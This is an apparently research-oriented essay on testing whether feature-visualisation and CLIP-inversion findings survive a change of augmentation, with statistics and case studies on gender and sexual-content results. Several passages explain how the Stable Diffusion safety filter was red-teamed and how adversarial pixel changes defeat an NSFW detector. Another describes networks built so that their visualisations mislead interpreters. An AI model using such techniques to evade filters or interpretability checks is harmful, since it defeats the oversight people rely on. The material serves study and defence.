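In a hypothetical experiment with one profession and 100 seeds per cell, the scorer labels 98 affine images and 91 ColorShift images as men. On photographs matched to the affine images, $a$ is 0.99 and $b$ is 0.03, but on photographs recoloured like the ColorShift images, $a$ falls to 0.92 and $b$ rises to 0.05. The corrected shares are 0.95/0.96 and 0.86/0.87, both about 99 per cent. The scorer's errors would then account for the whole 7-point drop. If the scorer had been as accurate on the recoloured photographs as on the others, the corrected ColorShift share would be 92 per cent, and most of the drop would remain.

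Calibrating the scorer on photographs alone will not reveal every error. The classifiers in the face study would have passed such a calibration because they rejected nearly all the wrong photographs, but they accepted most of the wrong reconstructions. People should therefore also label a random sample of the generated images from each cell. If their labels and the scorer's differ more in one cell than in the other, the scorer is unreliable for comparing them.

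### The difference between seeds is the baseline

The same recipe produces different images from different seeds. A difference between affine and ColorShift images counts only if it is larger than that.

Let $D_{AA}$ be the average distance between two affine images from different seeds, $D_{CC}$ the same for ColorShift, and $D_{AC}$ the average distance between an affine image and a ColorShift image, again from different seeds. The excess due to the recipe is

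$$D_{AC}-\tfrac12\,(D_{AA}+D_{CC}).$$

If $D_{AC}$ is 0.42, $D_{AA}$ is 0.40 and $D_{CC}$ is 0.41, the excess is only 0.015, so images from different recipes are barely further apart than images from the same recipe. When the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the excess estimates half the squared distance between the average affine embedding and the average ColorShift embedding, where each embedding is scaled to length 1 before averaging. It can therefore miss a recipe that makes the images more varied without changing their average, so $D_{AA}$ and $D_{CC}$ are worth reporting separately.

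To test whether an excess could arise by chance, the researcher randomly swaps or keeps the labels "affine" and "ColorShift" within each pair of images that share a seed, recalculates the excess, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the excess is at least as large as the observed one.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski generated each Stable Diffusion feature with the same five seeds, so they could compare one feature across seeds and different features on the same seed. One feature produced human figures across seeds at two of the three stages of image generation they examined. Another produced butterfly shapes at one stage and noise that varied with the seed at the other two. While choosing starting images, they saw a house-like structure for one channel, then found it on unrelated channels with the same seed, which showed that it came from the seed rather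 than the channel. A test of augmentations also needs to compare different features on the same seed, because cells that share their starting noise may share a structure that came from the noise.

Five seeds are enough to catch such an artefact but too few for the shuffling test. With five matched pairs, there are $2^5=32$ ways to swap the labels, and swapping all five leaves the excess unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six pairs, the minimum is about 0.03.

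### Different images can show the same feature

Images that differ by more than the seed baseline may still not contradict each other. A unit can respond to several kinds of image, often called its facets, and each recipe may favour a different one. For example, the GoogLeNet unit for fur texture at first looked like a detector of dogs' heads. If one recipe had shown heads and another plain fur, each image would have been accurate but incomplete. Facets can also be less closely related, as in the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

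The term that *Feature Visualization* adds to make the images differ uses a Gram matrix $G$ for each image, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions, summed over the whole image. The term is

$$-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\cos\big(\mathrm{vec}(G_a),\,\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes the matrix out as one long list. Maximising it pushes the images towards different textures. The pressure to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, so an object that appears only in a diverse batch needs confirmation from photographs.

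Running more seeds is not a substitute for testing whether a finding survives a change of augmentation. Cadena, Weis and colleagues showed why in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, using a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes at a certain angle almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. Every position of the bands drove the model cell to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, but one position drove it slightly more than the others. Four of six independent runs converged on that one image, which made the cell look selective for position even though it tolerated all of them.

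Their remedy is to maximise, over a batch of $n$ images,

$$\sum_i y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term is the unit's activation. The second is higher for images to which a separate model of natural images assigns high probability. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured in the network's preceding layer. Cadena and colleagues use the smallest distance because the average can be high even when the batch contains only two opposite images, each repeated many times. They raise $\lambda$ as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum.

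In one layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, this at least doubled the smallest distance for every unit. The same network with random weights had substantially less tolerance, so training had produced much of the tolerance.

Diverse optimisation can help show whether two recipes reveal different facets of a unit or contradict each other. Suppose affine images of a unit show fur and ColorShift images show eyes. The researcher runs diverse optimisation with the affine recipe and looks for eyes among images that keep 90 per cent of the activation. If eyes appear, and photographs of eyes also activate the unit, the two recipes show different facets. If eyes never appear and photographs of eyes don't activate the unit, ColorShift probably introduced the eyes.

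The optimisation target limits what this test can reveal. Maximising a whole channel makes the result independent of position by construction, so it cannot show whether a single neuron tolerates shifts. For one VGG-19 unit, Cadena and colleagues found a circular pattern with rays when they optimised the neuron alone. Optimising over all positions instead produced a field of slanted edges with no circle, and random shifts can hide a shape in the same way.

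Szokalski and Modrzejewski changed one setting at a time in their calibration tests on a Stable Diffusion feature. Stronger transforms alone produced cable-like images, and so did each of two penalties on the values being optimised. Agreement between these three different constraints is better evidence for cables than a single tuned configuration could give, although the original muddy texture might still be a weaker facet of the feature.

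### A hypothetical example in numbers

Return to the hypothetical profession, and assume that calibration found the scorer almost perfect in both cells. The scorer labels 98 of 100 affine images and 91 of 100 ColorShift images as men. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98\times0.02}{100}+\frac{0.91\times0.09}{100}}\approx0.032.$$

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.8 to 13.2 points. It excludes zero, so by this calculation the rate changed, but the evidence is borderline. The calculation uses a normal approximation, which is rough when one cell contains only two women. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation and gives a p-value of about 0.06.

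Matched seeds can settle whether the finding survives. If each affine image starts from the same noise as a ColorShift image, only the pairs whose labels differ are evidence of a change. Suppose the two seeds that produced women under affine also did so under ColorShift. Then seven pairs changed, all from man to woman, and McNemar's exact test for paired data gives a p-value of 0.016. If those two seeds instead produced men under ColorShift, nine pairs changed from man to woman and two from woman to man, and the p-value is 0.065. The totals are the same in both cases, so a study should publish the paired results as well as the totals.

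A claim that the images show "mostly men" sets a lower bar. For a single rate $\hat p$ from $n$ images, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent. It behaves better than the normal approximation when the rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. For 91 out of 100 it runs from about 84 to 95 per cent. The lower end is far above one half, so "mostly men" survives the change of recipe. Tying the result to the profession still requires the neutral prompt.

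The absence of a significant difference does not establish the stronger claim that the recipe makes no practical difference. With ten seeds per cell, 10 men under one recipe against 8 under another gives a p-value of 0.47, even though the observed gap is 20 points. Equivalence testing instead takes a meaningful difference as the null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say 10 points, then runs two one-sided tests, one against a true difference of 10 points or more and one against a true difference of −10 points or less. Rejecting both at the 5 per cent level is equivalent to finding that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10 points.

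Here the 90 per cent interval runs from about 1.8 to 12.2 points, so the experiment has not shown that the two rates are within 10 points of each other. If the rates stayed at 98 and 91 per cent, about 310 seeds per cell would narrow the interval enough to show this. The rates would still differ, but they would be close enough by the chosen standard.

### A hundred seeds are not a hundred prompts

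All of these intervals concern one prompt, so they cannot support a claim about professions in general.

When images from the same prompt resemble one another, each additional one contributes less. With $m$ seeds per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of images that share a prompt, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, 1,000 images made from ten prompts with 100 seeds each are equivalent to about 33 independent images. Using forty prompts with 25 seeds each raises that to about 122 for the same total.

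A simple way to compare recipes is to calculate the difference for each prompt and analyse those differences. Suppose ten professions show an average drop of 7 points under ColorShift, with a standard deviation of 12 points between professions. The 95 per cent interval for the average drop, using the t distribution for ten values, runs from −1.6 to 15.6 points. The drop for the original profession may be real, but ten professions are too few to show that ColorShift lowers the rate in general. The prompts also need to come from a list drawn up in advance, because choosing professions that gave striking images would make the association look more common than it is.

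### Four verdicts

The outcome depends on the exact claim, so the same images can support different verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | The claim as written holds under both recipes, within the agreed margin if it states a size | "Mostly men", with 98 and 91 men out of 100 |
| Survives in direction only | The direction holds under both, but the size changed or equality remains unproven | "About 98 per cent men", with the same counts |
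| Fails | The new recipe gives good evidence against the claim, and the checks on activation, scorer and facets do not explain it | "Mostly men", with 98 and 35 men out of 100 |
| Cannot be tested with this transform | The transform disturbs the property itself, the optimisation fails, or no scorer passes calibration | A preference for red over blue, under ColorShift |

A finding should count as failed only when there is evidence against it. If a recipe produces 35 men out of 100, the Wilson interval ends at about 45 per cent, so "mostly men" is false for that recipe. If it produces 55, the interval runs from 45 to 64 per cent. Because that range includes 50 per cent, the researcher should add seeds or report the result as undecided.

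The last verdict is easy to misuse, because researchers could use it to save any favoured finding that disappears. They can prevent this by deciding before the experiment which properties each transform disturbs, and how low an activation or how poor a calibration would rule out a test. The verdict applies only to the transform tested, so a colour preference may still pass or fail under random affine transforms.

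## A worked case: findings about CLIP from inverted images

Two studies with overlapping authors drew conclusions about CLIP using different augmentations. Ghiasi and colleagues used ColorShift in their 2022 work on vision transformers, and Kazemi and colleagues used random affine transforms in their 2024 work on inversion. Neither study reports repeating its findings with the other's transforms, so nobody yet knows which findings would survive the change, though some are much more vulnerable to it than others.

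| Finding | Judged by | Evidence apart from optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP has units for music and morbidity (2022) | People | Photographs that activate the units |
| Transformers use backgrounds better than convolutional networks (2022) | Classification accuracy | The whole test |
| CLIP can blend concepts (2024) | People | None reported |
| Neutral prompts can give nearly all men or nearly all women (2024) | Another CLIP model | CLIP scores of photographs, in separate work |
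| Harmless prompts can give sexual images (2024) | People and a filter that uses CLIP | Words close to some prompts in CLIP's embedding |
| More training data gives better images (2024) | People | None reported |
| CLIP confuses who does what to whom (2024) | People | Tests on photographs and captions |

### Units for music and morbidity

The image for the music unit showed a disco ball. The photographs that activated the unit most included boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer. The image for the morbidity unit resembled skulls beside tombstones, and its photographs included zombies, skeletons and bloody weapons. Ghiasi and colleagues printed seven of the ten ImageNet photographs that activated each unit most.

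Random affine transforms might produce a loudspeaker instead of the disco ball, but that would only show another facet of the unit. The photographs would stay the same, because the model processed them without ColorShift. The claim that one unit responds to many kinds of musical object therefore hardly depends on the choice of augmentations.

The musical interpretation could still be wrong because disco balls, records and loudspeaker cones are all round, so a unit for shiny round objects might respond strongly to many of the same photographs. Measuring the unit's response to violins and sheet music, and then to wheels and plates, would distinguish the two explanations. For the morbidity unit, greyscale copies of the photographs would show whether its response depends on dark or red colours, which the ColorShift image cannot show.

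For a third CLIP unit, the photographs showed that repetition mattered more than the kind of object repeated. The unit's optimised image showed a crowd of people, which on its own would suggest a crowd detector.

Ghiasi and colleagues also claim that transformers trained only as classifiers lack such units, which is harder to establish from examples. The layers they visualised contain 36,864 features per model (3,072 in each of 12 blocks), and a few striking cases can prove that one model has a kind of unit but not that another lacks it. Counting such units in both models by a fixed rule would be better evidence. The claim that they exist in CLIP has some outside support, since Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that some CLIP neurons respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of its written name.

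### Backgrounds without visualisation

The second 2022 finding also began with the images, when Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that visualisations of transformers had better backgrounds than those of convolutional networks. ColorShift or jitter could easily have caused this difference by suiting one architecture better than the other.

They tested the idea on photographs instead. ImageNet supplies boxes drawn around the objects in some of its training images, so they could hide either the object or everything around it and measure how often the right class was among a network's five best guesses. The models were classifiers, not CLIP. These are their normalised scores for two of the eight:

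| Network | Full image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 (transformer) | 99.22 | 95.64 | 31.59 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98.00 | 89.69 | 18.69 |

The other six networks fit the pattern. The lowest-scoring of the four transformers scored 28.10 on backgrounds alone, while the highest-scoring of the four convolutional networks scored 19.68.

These numbers don't depend on the augmentations used in feature visualisation, but they have other limits. As Ghiasi and colleagues point out, a box around a wolf also contains some of the snow at its feet, so the transformers' lead on "object only" images may partly come from leftover background. The "background only" scores are less affected by this problem, since a box usually covers the whole object. But these were training images, and a network may have memorised which background went with which label. The transformers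 and convolutional networks also came from different collections of pretrained models, so their training may have differed as well as their architecture. Repeating the test on validation images, with networks trained in the same way, would deal with the last two problems.

### Blended concepts, and what later inversions changed

Kazemi and colleagues report that inverted images can combine ideas that seldom occur together, as in the image for "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals". They judged this by eye, mostly on one model, ViT-B/16, and showed that images inverted from other CLIP models could also combine ideas this way.

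ColorShift would probably leave the panda and the flasks recognisable. It is harder to decide what counts as blending, because the objective rewards an image for matching everything in the prompt. A model that treated the prompt as a list of words would also give a high score to an image with a panda, a laboratory coat and some chemicals. "A snail made of harp", another prompt from the paper, is a stricter test because one object has to be made from the other. One could test the claim without any optimisation by showing CLIP ordinary drawings of a snail beside a harp and of a snail made from a harp, and checking which scores higher for the prompt.

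Later work has changed the augmentation, but always together with other parts of the method. Fort and Whitaker used only random shifts of up to 56 pixels and pixel noise, with no rotation, scaling or colour change, and still got coherent scenes such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland, largely because they represented the image at multiple resolutions. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ordinary CLIP produced meaningful images once the researchers optimised several augmented copies together, although robust models gave clearly better ones. These results suggest that recognisable inversions of CLIP do not depend on the 2024 recipe.

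D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, used colour, scale and shear augmentations. They also replaced the grid of pixels with a small neural network that computes a colour for each position. Their comparison on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, includes the 2024 method:

| Method | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) | CLIP similarity (higher is better) |
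|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| Fort and Whitaker, one model | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Fort and Whitaker, three models | 121.6 | 8.36 | 36.9 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

The 2024 method has by far the highest CLIP similarity and the lowest Inception score, probably because it optimises CLIP similarity directly for 3,400 steps and gains some of that similarity from patterns that do little to improve the picture. Such patterns could also affect the 2024 study's two most serious findings, since both rely on a CLIP model for evaluation.

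None of these three follow-ups appears to repeat the 2024 counts of gender or sexual content. The method of D'Orazio and colleagues would also be poorly suited to repeating them, because it starts from a blurred picture, retrieved for having a caption similar to the prompt, and pulls the result towards the embeddings of similar photographs. If the starting picture for "a mechanic" showed a man, the finished image might show one for that reason alone.

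### Men, women and the neutral prompt

Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for "a successful student in university" and classified them with a second CLIP model, which labelled 98 as men and 2 as women. (One caption gives the number of men as 100, but the text and table both give 98.) For nurse, kindergarten teacher and midwife, all 100 images were classed as women. For firefighter, construction worker and mechanic, only 1 to 3 out of 100 were.

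The status prompts make the student result difficult to interpret. "A person with a low-paying job" gave 3 women, while "a person with a high-paying job" and a prompt describing a criminal each gave 4. Since opposite descriptions gave similar results, the model may default to men whenever a prompt mentions a person without a strong cue to gender. The study has no plain "a person" prompt to check this. Its figures therefore support a male default better than a link between men and success.

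The professions are more informative because they point in both directions. A default towards men cannot produce 100 female nurses.

ColorShift would make the colours of hair, make-up and clothing less reliable, so the optimiser might rely more on shapes such as long hair or a beard, which could change these rates. ColorShift could also change the rates by affecting the judge, which is the same type of CLIP model that Dahal and colleagues found sensitive to colour jitter.

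The judge is itself a CLIP model, so it may also share the association under test. If both models link hospital wards with women, the judge might class an unclear figure as a woman because of the ward. Kazemi and colleagues also added a gender to every prompt, which provides a partial check. The judge classed all 100 images for the male version of the nurse prompt as men, so a ward does not override clear signs of a man. This is weak evidence about unclear figures, so a random sample still needs human labels.

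Evidence from ordinary images supports the direction of the nurse result. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measured CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity, on one set of images of male and female medical professionals. Images of men scored 0.02 higher on average than images of women for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". These measurements did not use inverted images, so the choice of augmentation could not have produced the differences.

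They are also small, which raises the question of how inversion gets from a slight preference to 100 out of 100. The answer is that it looks for the highest score and does not sample typical images. Suppose that the best picture of a man a run can reach scores $\delta$ higher on average than the best picture of a woman, and that each score varies independently between seeds with standard deviation $s$. If every run ends with the higher-scoring picture, the share of men is

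$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta=0.03$ and $s=0.01$, the share is 98 per cent. If a different recipe doubled the variation between seeds, it would fall to 86 per cent, and if the recipe instead cut the advantage to 0.01, it would fall to 76 per cent. Real optimisation does not compare two finished pictures like this, but the example shows why 98 per cent is a poor estimate of how strongly CLIP prefers men, or of how many men its training data contain.

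"Mostly men" will probably survive ColorShift for the student prompt. The exact rate may well not.

### Sexual images and the filter that counted them

Kazemi and colleagues report sexual images for several harmless prompts, including "a beautiful landscape" and "the map of the African continent". For the landscape they confirmed three images, each from different starting noise, with the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. They then used the checker to count flagged images for the names of nine celebrities, with 100 images per name from each of three models. All three have the ViT-B/16 architecture. One is OpenAI's, and the other two are open models trained on LAION-2B and LAION-400M, public collections of about two billion and 400 million captioned images. Adding up the counts gives:

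| Training data | Five women (500 images) | Four men (400 images) | All nine (900 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, unpublished | 331 (66.2%) | 56 (14.0%) | 387 (43.0%) |
| LAION-2B | 86 (17.2%) | 42 (10.5%) | 128 (14.2%) |
| LAION-400M | 184 (36.8%) | 44 (11.0%) | 228 (25.3%) |

The men's rates barely differ between models, so nearly all the difference comes from the women's names.

How far to trust these counts depends on how the checker works. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code. The checker computes an embedding $V(x)$ of the image with an OpenAI CLIP model and compares it with 17 stored embeddings $t_j$, each with its own threshold $\tau_j$. It flags the image if

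$$\max_{j}\big[\cos(V(x),t_j)-\tau_j\big]>0.$$

The thresholds become stricter when an image resembles any of three further stored concepts. Rando and colleagues recovered the words behind the 17 embeddings, all of which concern nudity or sex.

This is nearly the same calculation as in inversion, which raises the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt. If a prompt's embedding lies close to one of the 17 concepts, moving an image towards the prompt also tends to move it towards the concept, whatever the picture shows. Kazemi and colleagues found that at least one celebrity's name lies close to many sexual words in CLIP's embedding space. The checker might therefore flag images inverted from that name partly because of the name itself. The checker's CLIP encoder is larger than the inverted one, which should weaken the effect but may not remove it.

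Rando and colleagues found false positives of this sort. A non-sexual prompt that placed one public figure in swimwear triggered the filter in 8 of 15 attempts. The filter never triggered when they replaced that person's name with "a man", "a woman" or the name of either of two other public figures. They also found that some abstract images land close to the forbidden concepts, which is a concern for inverted images because many are partly abstract.

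Optimised pixels can badly mislead this kind of detector. The work on robust CLIP models tested a detector that adds a small classifier to CLIP ViT-L/14. The detector correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of safe images, but only 13.1 per cent after the researchers changed the pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to push the embeddings towards those of unsafe images. The researchers deliberately attacked the detector's own encoder. Inversion doesn't target that encoder or try to fool the detector, so the result shows that such errors are possible but not how often inversion causes them.

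Colour is another source of error. A smooth curved surface may look like a hill when it is green and like a body when it is skin-coloured. ColorShift could therefore lower the checker's count by removing skin tones, or raise it by making images more abstract. It would be hard to tell from the count alone whether the content had changed.

Such filters also tend to make more mistakes on women, which is a further problem for the contrast between women and men. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, audited three filters and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in everyday scenes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three filters on works of art, which may resemble inverted images more than photographs do. Two of the three wrongly flagged women more often, and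 the filters disagreed with one another.

A general bias in the checker against images of women cannot explain the whole table, because the checker flagged 66 per cent of the women's images from OpenAI's model and 17 per cent of those from the LAION-2B model. But the checker also uses an OpenAI model, and patterns fitted to one OpenAI model may transfer better to another than patterns fitted to a model trained on LAION-2B. Bias against women and this better transfer could together explain much of the table. The LAION-2B images may also have been less recognisable, since the study reports no measure of recognisability.

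Some of the supporting evidence does not use inverted images. How close a name is to sexual words depends on the text encoder, so image augmentation cannot affect it. Kazemi and colleagues also found sexual words among the 200 words closest to an ordinary internet photograph of one of the women. Both results are stronger evidence of an association than a flagged inversion, but they need a comparison, because the list of 11,913 candidate words included two collections of obscenities and one of body parts, and the words closest to two men's names also included swear words. Counting the sexual words closest to many men's and women's names, by a rule fixed in advance, would show how unusual these cases are.

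The word test gives the opposite result for the landscape. None of the 20 words closest to the prompt was sexual, but the words closest to the finished image were mostly obscenities and insults. The offensive content therefore entered during optimisation and may be an artefact of the recipe. Running the same test on unflagged inversions and on images of pure noise would show whether odd images are generally close to rare, offensive words.

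Anyone repeating the count of these images needs a filter that is not based on CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (2024) evaluates several filters, including Stable Diffusion's, Q16 and NudeNet, on real and AI-generated images. Q16 would not help, since it also matches CLIP embeddings against stored prompts, as *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains. NudeNet is a separate detector, but it may also be biased against women or make errors on strange colours, so it needs calibration and a sample of human labels.

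### Does more training data give better images?

Kazemi and colleagues compared inversions of three CLIP models with the same ResNet50 architecture. One was trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-caption pairs, and the others on collections of 12 million and 15 million. The first model's images looked better, so they suggested that the success of inversion depends on the amount of training data.

The comparison keeps the recipe and architecture constant, but it effectively covers only two dataset sizes, because 12 and 15 million are almost the same. The datasets also differ in their sources and captions. Fort and Whitaker found some CLIP models particularly bad at generating images for no obvious reason, so three models are too few to single out data size as the cause.

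A second comparison in the same section is much weaker. Kazemi and colleagues note that their CLIP images look better than the earlier images from ImageNet classifiers in *Plug-In Inversion*, and suggest that the size of the training set may be responsible. But the augmentation and the objective also differed. The earlier recipe used ColorShift, while the CLIP recipe used affine transforms.

ColorShift could widen the gap between the three ResNet50 models if those trained on less data are less robust to unusual colours, or narrow it if it removes noise from their inverted images. To test the claim properly, a researcher would train one architecture on random subsets of a single dataset, then invert each model with both recipes and measure how often people recognise the results.

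### The kitten that chased the dog

The prompt "a big dog chasing a small kitten" gave an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP treats a prompt more like a set of words than a sentence.

This finding about word order is among those least likely to depend on either transform. Random scaling enlarges both animals together, so the kitten stays bigger than the dog, and ColorShift does not change their sizes. However, the example is only one image. If CLIP ignored word order completely, swapping the two animals in the prompt should produce a big kitten about as often as the original prompt does. Running each prompt with a hundred seeds would show whether it does.

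A second example, about a mannequin in a black jacket and a gold skirt, involves matching colours to garments. ColorShift would be a poor test of this example because it changes the colours.

The best evidence again comes from tests that don't use optimised images. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yamada, Tang and Yildirim, who gave CLIP an image of a yellow lemon beside a purple aubergine. CLIP selected purple as the lemon's colour. Shuffling the words of a caption also made little difference to its score. The general finding would therefore stand even if a ColorShift image showed the dog chasing the kitten.

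### Why contrasts are safer than rates

A scorer's errors do less harm to a comparison than to a single rate. If $a$ and $b$ are again the shares it flags among images with and without the content, the measured rates for two models or prompts with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ by

$$q_1-q_2=(a-b)(p_1-p_2).$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$ and both are the same for the two groups, errors shrink the difference between the groups but cannot create or reverse it. If ColorShift made the safety checker miss half the images it now flags, the total would fall from 387 to about 194 for OpenAI's model and from 128 to 64 for the LAION-2B model. OpenAI's model would still have about three times as many flagged images.

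That protection disappears when the scorer or the recipe treats the groups differently. The safety checker may do so because of its errors on women and its relation to OpenAI's model. The recipe may also do so, because Kazemi and colleagues used one set of transforms for all three models. If those transforms suited OpenAI's model best, that model would produce clearer images of every kind, including sexual ones, and ColorShift might suit a different model.

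How well a difference between models survives a change of recipe depends partly on how consistent it is across prompts. OpenAI's model had more flagged images than the LAION-2B model for eight of the nine names. The average difference was 29 points, with a 95 per cent interval across names of about 4 to 53. OpenAI's model had more than the LAION-400M model for only six names, and one woman's name gave 9 flagged images with OpenAI's model and 50 with LAION-400M. The average difference was 18 points, with an interval of about −7 to 42, so this ordering is uncertain even with the recipe unchanged. Both intervals are rough because there are only nine names and they were not chosen at random.

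The gender contrast is much larger. The nurse and mechanic prompts differ by 97 points, so a new recipe would have to affect the two very differently to remove the gap. I would rerun the safety-checker comparison first, because it depends most on a doubtful scorer and supports the most serious claim. Repeating it under ColorShift takes 2,700 images.

 

Kazemi and colleagues add a caution that would apply even if every count survived. CLIP normally scores or encodes images and text, but they used it to generate images, and the behaviour they found may not appear in its normal use. A search engine built on CLIP, for instance, ranks existing photographs rather than searching all possible images for the one that scores highest. To learn whether it favours men for "a successful student", one would have to test it on photographs of students.

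## What agreement between augmentations cannot show

If a finding appears under both random affine transforms and ColorShift, it probably isn't a side effect of either one. It could still be false, because both sets of images come from gradient ascent on the same model and can be misleading in the same way. Suppose each augmentation gives a misleading image for 20 per cent of units. If the errors were independent, both images would be misleading for only 4 per cent of units. If gradient ascent itself caused every error, both images would be misleading for the same 20 per cent, and comparing them would reveal none of the errors.

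### A network built to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks respond to photographs. In their main example, a unit added to GoogLeNet responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut.

The trick takes a small circuit. Let $D$ be the activation of an existing doughnut unit and $F$ that of an existing feather unit. A separate classifier outputs $E=1$ for a photograph and $E=0$ for a synthetic image. With a large constant $k$, the new unit computes, in effect,

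$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)).$$

If $D=3$, $F=8$ and $k=100$, the unit outputs 8 for a photograph and 3 for a synthetic image. Gradient ascent starts from noise, which the classifier labels as synthetic, so it climbs $D$ throughout. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every visualisation in the final layer this way, the network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their second method needs no classifier. They added a filter to a layer of ResNet-50 and set its threshold so high that no photograph switched it on. Visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they switch the filter on, and it dominates the image. All 512 units in the layer gave nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

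Comparing augmentations might expose the first method. If the classifier misclassified ColorShift images as photographs, those images would show feathers while the affine images showed doughnuts. But someone who expected the comparison could train the classifier on both kinds of image. The second method should work against any visualisation procedure that pushes the activation far enough beyond its natural range.

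Geirhos and colleagues accept that such sabotage may rarely be plausible. They use it to prove that a unit's visualisation can fail to match its behaviour on photographs, and then look for the same problem in an ordinary network.

### Do photographs and visualisations activate the same units?

For this test they visualised the class units in GoogLeNet's last layer, because everyone knows what those units should detect. They then ran each visualisation through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is high when two lists rank their entries in a similar order. They rescaled it to

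$$\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ compares a visualisation with photographs of its class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of one class with each other, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1. A score of 0 means that a cat visualisation resembles photographs of cats no more than photographs of cats resemble photographs of pizzas.

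The scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

I think the test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Photographs of aeroplanes share blue sky as well as wings, so showing only wings in a visualisation would lower its similarity score even if the unit responded only to wings. Odd colours and repeated fragments could lower the score too. Recolouring photographs to match the visualisations, as in the calibration of a scorer, would show how much of the drop comes from colour alone. Even so, a score near 0 in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, is a good reason for doubt. A high score would be weaker evidence in favour of the visualisations,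 as Geirhos and colleagues say, because similar activations can come from different computations.

The test takes little enough compute to run on the images from every recipe. If affine and ColorShift images both show a cat's face but both score near 0 in the middle layers, their agreement is weak evidence of how the network recognises cats in photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

The theoretical part of the critique concerns what anyone could infer from perfect visualisations. Suppose a researcher knows which images activate a unit most and least, and knows both activations. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error for a general neural network, because some other network with the same two extremes will always make the method err by at least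 that much. The limit also applies to monotonic and convex functions.

A unit with two pixels shows why. Let both pixels run from 0 to 1, and let the unit compute

$$f(x_1,x_2)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2.$$

For any $w$ between 0 and 1, two white pixels give the maximum response and two black pixels give the minimum. But the response to one white and one black pixel, $f(1,0)$, equals $w$, so a unit with $w = 0.9$ and a unit with $w = 0.1$ respond differently to that input even though their visualisations are identical.

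Changing the augmentation doesn't reveal the ninefold difference here. Random flips replace both weights with their average, and ColorShift multiplies the expected gradient by 1.18, so each recipe still produces two white pixels for both units.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for an unknown network, but they do not show that visualisations of trained networks are usually uninformative. Experiments are needed to determine how useful visualisations are in practice. An augmented optimisation gives slightly more information than a single maximum, because a high average means that the unit stays active when the image shifts or changes colour, but this information still covers only inputs close to one synthetic image.

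### Predicting activations from reference images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images that activated a GoogLeNet channel strongly or weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images from the method of Olah and colleagues or real photographs.

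In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72 per cent against 91. With only one strongly activating reference image, people were right about 65 per cent of the time when it was synthetic and about 73 per cent when it was a photograph. Experts did no better than lay participants, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

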